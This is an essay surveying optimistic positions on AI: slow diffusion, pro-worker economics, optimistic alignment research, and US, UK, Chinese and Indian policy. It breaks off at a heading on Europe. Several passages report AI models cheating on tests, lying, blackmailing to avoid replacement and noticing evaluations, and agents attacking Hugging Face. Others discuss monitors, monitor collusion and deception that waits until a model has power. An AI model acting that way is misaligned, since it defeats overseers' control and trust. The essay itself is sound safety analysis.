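### Why they expect AI to spread slowly

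Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after firms reorganise and lawmakers change the law. AI changes the economy only once people use it, so a breakthrough in research need not change the economy suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

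Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The two had earlier worked with colleagues to list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. The two also describe a more complex model, which the software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

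Elsewhere, habits and organisation slow adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

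Some products also have to learn in the real world, which can slow their development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took over two decades because companies could not safely put large numbers of cars that drove badly on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument for slow diffusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. However, people had to work out how to run a factory on electric motors, whereas a capable enough AI system could do much of the work of figuring out how to use it. It still could not make patients in a drug trial recover sooner. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", disputes six theses, including slow diffusion,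 although the two sides have also published a joint statement of what they agree on.

### Control where people use AI

Many safety researchers worry that very capable AI systems will gain power over people, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but they would intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from acquiring much power.

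These academics take their methods mostly from engineering and computer security. A firm gives an AI agent access only to what its task requires, monitors it, makes its actions reversible where possible, and installs circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without properly checking them or make the system too slow to compete. They expect controlling AI to become a large part of many people's jobs.

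Firms will mostly want to do this, they argue, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and leads the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Their counterexample is social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so companies have faced few consequences for neglecting safety. Market pressure therefore works best when people can trace a harm to the product. Much office work may be more like social media, since few people would notice if an AI adviser made a bank's lending decisions slightly worse.

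Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. They argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. This is a good argument about clumsy systems, but a system that behaved well only until it had power would pass those early tests. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. Like Amodei, they need detection to work, but they need it less because limits on access would still constrain a system that went undetected.

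### Resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean limiting how many people can build or obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think the knowledge needed to build such AI is already too widespread for these limits to last, and that a society relying on them would be unprepared when a model leaked. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, an email filter can block suspicious messages whoever wrote them, while a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster.

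These academics acknowledge that encouraging open models and competition should help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, so somebody has to decide what evidence would justify the change.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan on safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its unpredictable new abilities could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that their case for safety does not rest on slow adoption, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They argued that safety from misuse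 depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how much society invests in defence.

The history of computer security makes Kapoor and Narayanan hopeful. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Nuclear nonproliferation has been at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time. But if restrictions give them only a few months, governments have to use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

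Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has not been building resilience. Doing so requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together, and they admit that the federal government is not known for doing either well. If policymakers do not improve, the two expect restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on institutions performing much better than they do now.

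### What 2026 has tested

AI research has sped up more than the 2025 essay suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI development, and they suspected that researchers' crowding around popular ideas was holding back new methods. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress in one, mostly because of help from AI (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This counts against their view of invention, but they had already said that their forecast of slow economic change did not depend on that view.

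Software engineering is a better test of that forecast, because it has few regulatory barriers and AI is very good at it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, call adoption there "exceptionally rapid", so the long delay between invention and use has not occurred in this profession. Their prediction about jobs has done better. They argue that the evidence is now strong enough to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of capability. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it and delivering it. In their view, AI shortens the writing, but the other two stages resist automation for reasons that better models alone will not remove. In September 2026, Narayanan added that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, yet they were releasing software only moderately faster.

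This is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment at current levels of AI capability, but weaker evidence about systems that could also decide what to build and take responsibility for delivering it.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which LeCun blamed on leaky sandboxes, supports these academics' belief that developers should limit what a system can reach, however it was trained. But it counts against their belief that self-interest will make firms do so, since OpenAI had the money, the expertise and strong commercial reasons to contain its agents.

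Narayanan also made his position more explicitly conditional in his July keynote, where he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, because he thinks the main obstacles to economic change are outside the laboratory.

Two months later, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work AI had automated. Narayanan disagreed with readers who took it as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion. The share of work at the chart's highest level of automation was still 0%, and he predicted that even if AI could do every task that people can specify, people would still do the hard-to-define work between the tasks. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. But he warned that full recursive self-improvement could remove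 it, and suggested that regulators target this closed loop rather than computing power. His suggestion is close to Amodei's speed limit and goes beyond the 2025 essay, which mostly supported regulating how people use AI, not how they develop it.

### The decisions and the assumption about time

The table follows the same conventions as the one for the companies.

| Who must act | Decision | By when | Status |
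|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Keep safety limits on high-stakes uses, and extend them to new ones | Before a use becomes common | Stated |
| Firms and public agencies | Restrict what each AI system can reach, and keep people overseeing it | Before giving it consequential work | Stated |
| Governments | Pay for stronger cyber defences, and improve screening of synthetic biology orders | Before open models match today's best | Stated |
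| Governments | Require developers to be transparent and report incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Before a serious accident | Stated |
| Regulators | Prevent closed-loop self-improvement that people cannot oversee | Before a company attempts it | Stated by Narayanan in 2026 |
| AI companies | Control AI as strictly in their own laboratories as a careful customer would | Now | Needed |
| Governments | Settle what would show that AI is no longer behaving normally | Before it happens | Needed |

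Nobody can choose whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, or how far it can surpass people who work with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that would test their view of AI's limits. They think AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their most important background assumption is that change will be slow enough for institutions to adapt. A regulator that needs five years to write and correct its rules has several chances to get them right if AI takes twenty years to transform an industry, but none if it takes three. Regulators and firms have some control over the pace, because they can refuse to use AI for dangerous work until it is reliable, but a firm that waits may lose customers to one that does not. The philosopher Dan Williams observes in *The Crazy AI People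 Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that predictions of superintelligence combine claims about AI's direction with claims about its speed and scale. A reader could accept the claims about direction and still side with Narayanan and Kapoor on speed.

### Automating work and augmenting it

Economists who think shared gains are possible worry less about speed than about whether companies build AI to automate tasks or to augment workers, which means helping them do their tasks better or do something new. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers stay indispensable and keep their bargaining power when machines complement them, but lose it when machines can replace them. The trap is that people who have lost economic and political power may be unable to get the policies that would restore it, so governments would have to act before people lose it.

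Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor is their colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They distinguish five kinds of technological change:

- Labour-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at what they already do.
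- Capital-augmenting technology improves machines at what machines already do.
- Automating technology moves tasks from workers to machines.
- Expertise-levelling technology lets people with less training do work that used to require an expert.
- New task-creating technology produces work that calls for new human expertise.

They think only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Levelling may help a nurse but reduce the value of a doctor's knowledge. Even augmentation can eliminate jobs, depending on demand. In an invented example, AI lets each accountant do twice as much work, and fees fall. If clients then want three times as much accounting, firms need 50% more accountants. If clients want only 1.5 times as much, firms need 25% fewer. Gabriel Unger, a Stanford researcher whose essay Wladawsky-Berger summarises, likewise asks whether the industries that AI affects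 most will shrink as a share of the economy if demand does not grow enough.

### What the economists want governments to change

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market will underinvest in pro-worker AI. Firms and developers have the wrong incentives, past choices shape later ones, and many people in the industry simply favour automation. An employer who automates a job keeps the savings, for example, while one who trains a worker may see that worker leave for a competitor. The economists consider nine policy directions, including these:

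- **Tax.** They want to reform the tax code. In a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, they proposed equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms, so that firms would not automate just to save tax.
- **Research and training.** They suggest targeted investment in health care and education, where governments are large customers and can influence what developers build. The 2023 memo also called for more public funding of research into technology that complements workers. Better AI tools could themselves help people learn skills faster.
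- **Competition.** They would enforce antitrust law, which could keep a few companies from deciding the direction of AI for everyone.
- **Ownership of expertise.** They propose intellectual property protection for what workers know, which could give workers a claim when a company builds a system from their know-how.

The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for a more equal economy, but complains in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* that he still doesn't know what the term means after reading the paper. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effect on jobs, in ways that planners in Washington can't predict. Both objections are strongest against policies that require officials to pick the right products in advance, since the same coding assistant might make a senior programmer more valuable and leave a junior one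 without work. Equal taxes and antitrust enforcement don't require that judgement, so the objections apply less to them than to targeted investment.

The economists also have to assume that there will be enough new tasks that people do better or more cheaply than AI, and no tax can guarantee this. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same assumption when they expect workers to move to whatever is not yet automated. If AI could learn each new task as quickly as people can, new tasks would no longer create many jobs.

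Slow change supports the economists' case less than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's. Regulators can often wait to see how people use a product before correcting the rules. But if early investments shape later ones, as Acemoglu and colleagues believe, companies may commit themselves to automation years before the effects appear in wages or employment. Governments would then have to change companies' incentives while the economy still looked normal and voters had little reason to demand it.

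## What optimistic alignment researchers rely on

Some alignment researchers believe that misaligned AI could kill or disempower humanity, but expect developers to prevent it. They think that training shapes a model's behaviour directly, that problems will appear in weak models before strong ones, that companies will want to fix them, and that AI can help with the research. Prevention still requires people to do the work, and the researchers disagree about how much of it companies will do unprompted.

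### The 2019 interviews

In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. All five expected AI to improve gradually rather than in one sudden leap.

Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, relied on this most openly. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and he expected developers to learn from those failures because nobody wants to build a misaligned system. He put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without extra work by people who focus on humanity's long-term future. He guessed, with little confidence, that the chance of catastrophe would be 70% if progress came in a jump. Together, these figures imply that he gave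 a jump at most about a one-in-seven chance, since 0.7 × 1/7 equals the entire 10% risk.

Christiano, then at OpenAI, saw several separate ways a catastrophe might be avoided. Alignment might be easy, a moderate effort might be enough, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. He estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Gleave gave only a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believed. But he complained that the field was chasing flashy results, and he doubted it would focus on reliability until commercial or outside pressure became strong. Hanson argued from the history of innovation, which consists mostly of small advances. He thought human-level AI was probably centuries away and that most early safety work would be wasted.

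The interviewers noticed that much of this reasoning was not technical. Some of it was about what companies would do, such as whether they would repair a faulty system or hack around the fault and carry on. Shah and Christiano both said that evidence about how institutions behave could change their minds.

Christiano has become much more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He wrote that automated research could make AI far more capable within months, and that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it has done. In 2019 he said he might change his mind if an AI system behaved well and then turned on its overseers without causing a catastrophe. He now cites recent incidents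 as evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. By November, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the one-year risk looked more like 10% than 1%.

### Karnofsky's case for luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a more modest argument in "Success without dignity" (2023), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Karnofsky thought that even if the safety field barely grew and made no surprising discoveries, humanity would still have a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. He insisted this was no reason to relax.

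Developers would first have to build safe, roughly human-level AI. They might manage this by luck, if their feedback was accurate enough that models were seldom rewarded for deceiving them, and if models learned what developers intended without forming ambitious goals of their own. Karnofsky found this plausible partly because the best models of the time learned mostly by predicting human text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He guessed that this balance would get worse, and it has, since reinforcement learning is now a large part of training.

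He also thought companies might take useful precautions for ordinary business reasons. They could train AI "watchdogs" to point out dangers in other models, or attack their own models in testing to avoid lawsuits.

Safe AI systems would then have to keep the dangerous ones rare. They might discover a cheap method of alignment that everyone could use, demonstrate the danger well enough to persuade governments to act, or fix enough security holes that even very capable AI could be contained. Karnofsky compared these imperfect defences to a bed net with holes, which still offers some protection against malaria. But he acknowledged that the same AI systems could also speed up work on more dangerous models, so his hopeful story depends on developers using enough of them for safety work.

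### How much control training gives

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were more confident, putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in "AI is easy to control" (2023). Byrnes (2023) quotes and disputes their main arguments in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

Most children grow up reasonably kind even though their parents can only reward, punish and set an example. Developers have much stronger tools for shaping an AI's behavior. They can see every weight in a neural network and use gradient descent, a procedure that calculates how to change each weight to make a desired response more likely. They can also reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, and the model won't remember earlier attempts.

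Belrose and Pope argued that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the plan would occupy circuits that could be improving the model's performance instead. Gradient descent would repurpose those circuits. This is a good argument if plotting contributes nothing to the model's score. But if a model scores well by misleading its grader, gradient descent will strengthen the circuits responsible. Developers therefore have to build graders that are hard to fool, and rebuild them as models improve.

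Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, objected that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. An AI system that kept learning as it worked might do the same, and it would also change between experiments. Byrnes wanted Belrose and Pope to say that their essay would not apply to such a system. In the discussion under *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Belrose said the argument did not require future AI to resemble today's language models, only that developers align AI by optimising its internals directly rather than through rewards and punishments. That is partly their choice, because they decide which kinds of AI to build.

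Nate Soares, who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them, and that understanding may come too late. He also doubted that a simulation could show what a system would do when it first saw a real opportunity to overpower people. If it took that opportunity, developers could not retrain it. Pope replied in a comment that Soares had misunderstood the point about access to the weights, which was not about interpretability. Gradient descent does work on networks that nobody understands. But developers can use it only to correct behaviour that they have managed to produce and grade, so Soares's worry about the first real opportunity remains.

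Even if control had an easy technical solution, Byrnes would expect an AI takeover. Someone trying to make money, win a war or see what happens might build an AI system that strongly wants a particular result. Belrose and Pope's optimism therefore also depends on people using the solution, and on either regulators or good defences to deal with those who don't.

### Leike's simple fixes

The best recent case for optimism comes from Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls being nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on software tests and lying. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

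Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI model audit another. The auditor puts the model into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, to provoke misbehaviour, and a separate model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude models improved greatly between May and November 2025. Leike was most struck by how simple the remedies were. Some example responses, practice scenarios and data for the reward system nearly eliminated one family of misbehaviour, which had included blackmailing people to avoid being replaced.

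Extra training against a known scenario might remove the behaviour only in similar situations, so the result is most convincing when new tests confirm it. Anthropic came closer to fixing the cause of another problem. Claude Opus 4.5 was often aware that it was being tested, and researchers traced much of this to one set of training data. After they removed the data, the model was less aware of tests and better aligned. However, Leike calls the audits very imperfect. He rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about the same as Opus 4.5, and six months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

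The progress has made some researchers more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can recover from many failures because no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over.

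Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's alignment work for weaknesses, agrees with much of this for current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most of them "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Ali (2026) reports that in September Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. Leike also thinks researchers are working "on easy mode", because they can still read and understand what models produce. They will lose that advantage once models are far more capable than people.

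### Whether AI can do the safety research

Leike argues that people need only build an AI researcher that is about as good as they are and aligned well enough to trust, which could then work out how to align superintelligence. He reasons that if people can solve that harder problem, an AI system at their level can too. Human experts could check its work because alignment is their own field. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

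Some of this research is hard to judge, though. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers, and automated alignment research is one of them. He suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model share a blind spot, they will replicate the error too. The developer would have to pay for independent checks, by people or by quite different models, while its competitors pressed ahead.

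Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, is optimistic but does not expect AI to solve the safety problem by doing the research itself. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) argued that companies would already be using AI in high-stakes work by the time it could do expert safety research. Good ideas also take time to spread. In 1996, cryptographers already knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking that data has not been altered, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore wants developers to spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety at all times, though he does not name a figure, rather than plan to work on safety first and everything else later.

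Barak's optimism depends on what he calls "bounded misalignment". In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he says that current models misread instructions, cut corners and break rules to finish a task, but mostly do not pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, one model can monitor another without the two conspiring, and developers can catch more failures by adding monitors.

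A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each monitor catches a failure with probability q, and there is a probability c that all the monitors collude with the model. The chance that n monitors all miss the failure is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose three monitors each catch 80% of failures. If they never collude and their misses are independent, all three will miss a failure only 0.8% of the time. If they collude 5% of the time, that rises to 5.8%, and adding more monitors can't bring it below 5%. A blind spot that all the monitors share has the same effect, even without collusion.

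Barak accepts that scheming may still emerge, so he wants developers to watch for it throughout training, before a model becomes good at hiding it. He also expects misalignment to either grow or shrink as each generation of AI helps build the next. He thinks developers can make it shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries. But it must shrink fast enough to offset the rising stakes, and Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that this was not yet happening.

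### What "noticed and fixed" requires

Shah thought incentives would make developers careful even when they were competing. Racing gives a company a slightly better chance of controlling the future and everyone a slightly higher risk of extinction, which he considered a bad trade. On this reasoning, racing pays only if

extra chance of winning × value of winning > extra risk × cost of catastrophe

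Shah said he would worry more if racing a little harder could bring decisive power, or if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real, because a company that believes the extra risk is zero will always race. Barak expects less from incentives than Shah does, because markets adapt slowly. Commercial aviation has strong incentives to be safe, yet it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold.

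Market pressure works best on harms that people can trace to a product. A company therefore gains little from looking for deception that no customer has noticed, and publishing what it finds may embarrass it. It may also remove only the symptom of a problem. If a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, the developer can train it to stop writing that, but the model may go on cheating. To fix the cause, the developer has to find out why cheating earned a reward, which takes longer and may delay a release.

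The prediction that problems would appear early has held up well. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many people dismissed the idea of a sudden AI takeover, saying there would be warning signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites. Such signs have now appeared. But according to Patel's interview with Christiano, companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

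These researchers also disagree about what to do with a worrying model. Christiano wants developers to slow down as necessary. Barak would generally keep releasing the best models to the public, with strong monitoring, because millions of users and independent researchers can spot failures that a closed laboratory would miss. He thinks secretly using a model to train its successor is riskier than selling it.

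In the table, "left to incentives" marks a decision that an author expects developers to make because it is in their interest.

| Who must act | Decision | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Look for hidden misalignment during training, testing and use | From the start of training | Stated by Barak |
| Developers | Publish evidence about risks and how well the fixes work | Before rivals build models with the same fault | Stated by Christiano |
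| Developers | Slow down if they cannot fix a serious problem | Before wider use, including internal use | Stated by Christiano; needed by Leike |
| Developers | Fix the cause and confirm it with fresh tests | Before training the next model | Left to incentives by Shah |
| Developers | Reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety | Now | Stated by Barak |
| Developers | Put automated researchers to work on alignment, with independent checks | Before models outgrow human understanding | Work on alignment stated by Leike; independent checks needed |
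| Developers | Build graders that models cannot easily fool | Before each round of reinforcement learning | Needed by Belrose and Pope |
| Governments and developers | Stop or contain AI built without these methods | Before such AI can cause a catastrophe | Needed by Belrose and Pope |

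## What governments say must go right

Company leaders want governments to inspect AI models and block the dangerous ones, and alignment researchers want someone to contain AI that others have built carelessly. Governments have optimistic plans of their own but define success differently. The United States wants to stay ahead, Britain now puts human control first, China and India emphasise access for poorer countries, and the European Union (EU) wants to catch up in AI while regulating it.

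### The American lead

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who directs science policy at the White House, sounded much like Romer when he called the future "something to be built, not awaited". The administration wants to build an American lead in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Donald Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, as saying that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power.

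The plan gives most of the work to federal agencies. They would repeal rules that slow AI down, speed up permits for data centres, enforce export controls and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The Commerce Department would test frontier models for risks to national security. Most of the recommendations have no deadline, though officials expected to carry them out within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That period ended in July 2026. Nobody has defined what would count as winning the race, so it is hard to say whether the plan is working.

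Even if the agencies do all of this and the United States stays well ahead of China, an American company could lose control of a model, or a criminal could use one to attack American hospitals. The plan therefore implicitly depends on American companies keeping their own models safe. The plan is stricter about biology. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the White House wanted agencies to enforce this rather than rely on promises.

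### Companies that police themselves

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which turns the implicit premise into a promise. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The accord therefore concerns AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out, and not only AI far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

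1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

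The fourth layer could be valuable. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who heard such warnings first-hand might have overruled the executives.

The third layer is weaker than it looks, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company whose controls were designed to do little could pass. The accord also sets no date for the first audit and no penalty for failing one. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in webindia123's *Trump-Tech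 czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Government testing is voluntary too. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that tells the federal government to work with companies on hardening computer systems against attack. The order binds federal agencies, but companies can choose whether to take part. Under the resulting framework, they may submit advanced models for government tests up to 30 days before public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). These tests could catch a model that would help hackers, but they would come too late for the danger that worries Amodei most, because by then a company may already have used the model to build its successor.

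The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. If Congress overrode those laws and added no duties of its own, companies would have fewer legal obligations than they do now.

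Trump's recent statements leave it unclear how far he would go in regulating AI. In October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". These positions are consistent if the guardrails are voluntary, but then American safety depends on companies keeping promises that nobody can enforce.

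### Britain moves from growth to control

In January 2025 the British government wanted growth above all. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the technology investor Matt Clifford, contains 50 recommendations. They include expanding public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and making regulators report each year on how they have helped AI innovation, both of which outsiders can check.

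By late 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had a different priority. In September he said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that "humans have to remain in control of this technology" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He still expected huge gains for health and productivity within a decade.

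Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four proposed guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
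- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might work inside the laboratories, which would make them embedded evaluators.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is partly a background assumption. Burnham had just received the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) from de Zoete and Burnikell, who lead the government's AI testing body. In a passage quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), they told him that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. They also thought, though highly uncertain, that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. Governments can't make alignment work by agreement, but they can agree to bar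 developers from using or further training a model that they can't show is under control. Burnham has not proposed this.

The second and third guardrails are decisions, and companies may resist them. Liam Byrne, the member of Parliament who questioned Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. He asked whether the laboratories would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories, including at Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene.

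The AI Security Institute will soon publish details of new international standards, which are due before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The government is asking AI developers to be transparent and responsible, but nobody has proposed a penalty for a developer that breaks the compact. The fines in Burnham's package come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed, and would apply to organisations that fail to prepare for attacks. The bill would also require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

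Britain is at least paying for defence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider essential. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### China and India want wide access

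China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai. The plan says AI can benefit all of humanity and asks countries to build digital infrastructure, share open technology and help developing countries acquire AI skills. China also wants governments to assess risks, set stricter rules where risks are higher and share information about threats. The plan mostly addresses governments, companies and international bodies together and sets no dates or penalties, so it is unclear who would be at fault if nothing happened. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate the work.

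The Chinese government is much more specific in its domestic rules. Since 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules are legally binding, but they largely concern the content chatbots produce and do little about a model escaping its developer's control in a laboratory. Chinese officials have addressed that danger in more general terms, as in November 2026, when China's account of talks with the United States called for keeping AI "always under human control".

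India made the fullest case for access when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India argued that AI can't do much for a country whose people lack affordable computing power, models that work in their languages, or the skills to use them. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, which includes a charter for spreading AI resources more widely. The charter is voluntary, so nobody has to supply chips or pay for them. India itself has gone further by subsidising a pool of tens of thousands of advanced chips that its researchers and start-ups can rent cheaply.

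Many of the benefits optimists describe require access to AI, but access does not make the technology safe. Even if every country had excellent AI at a low price, developers could still lose control of a model, and attackers would have excellent AI too. India's optimism therefore depends on safety work done mainly in other countries.

### Europe's binding rules

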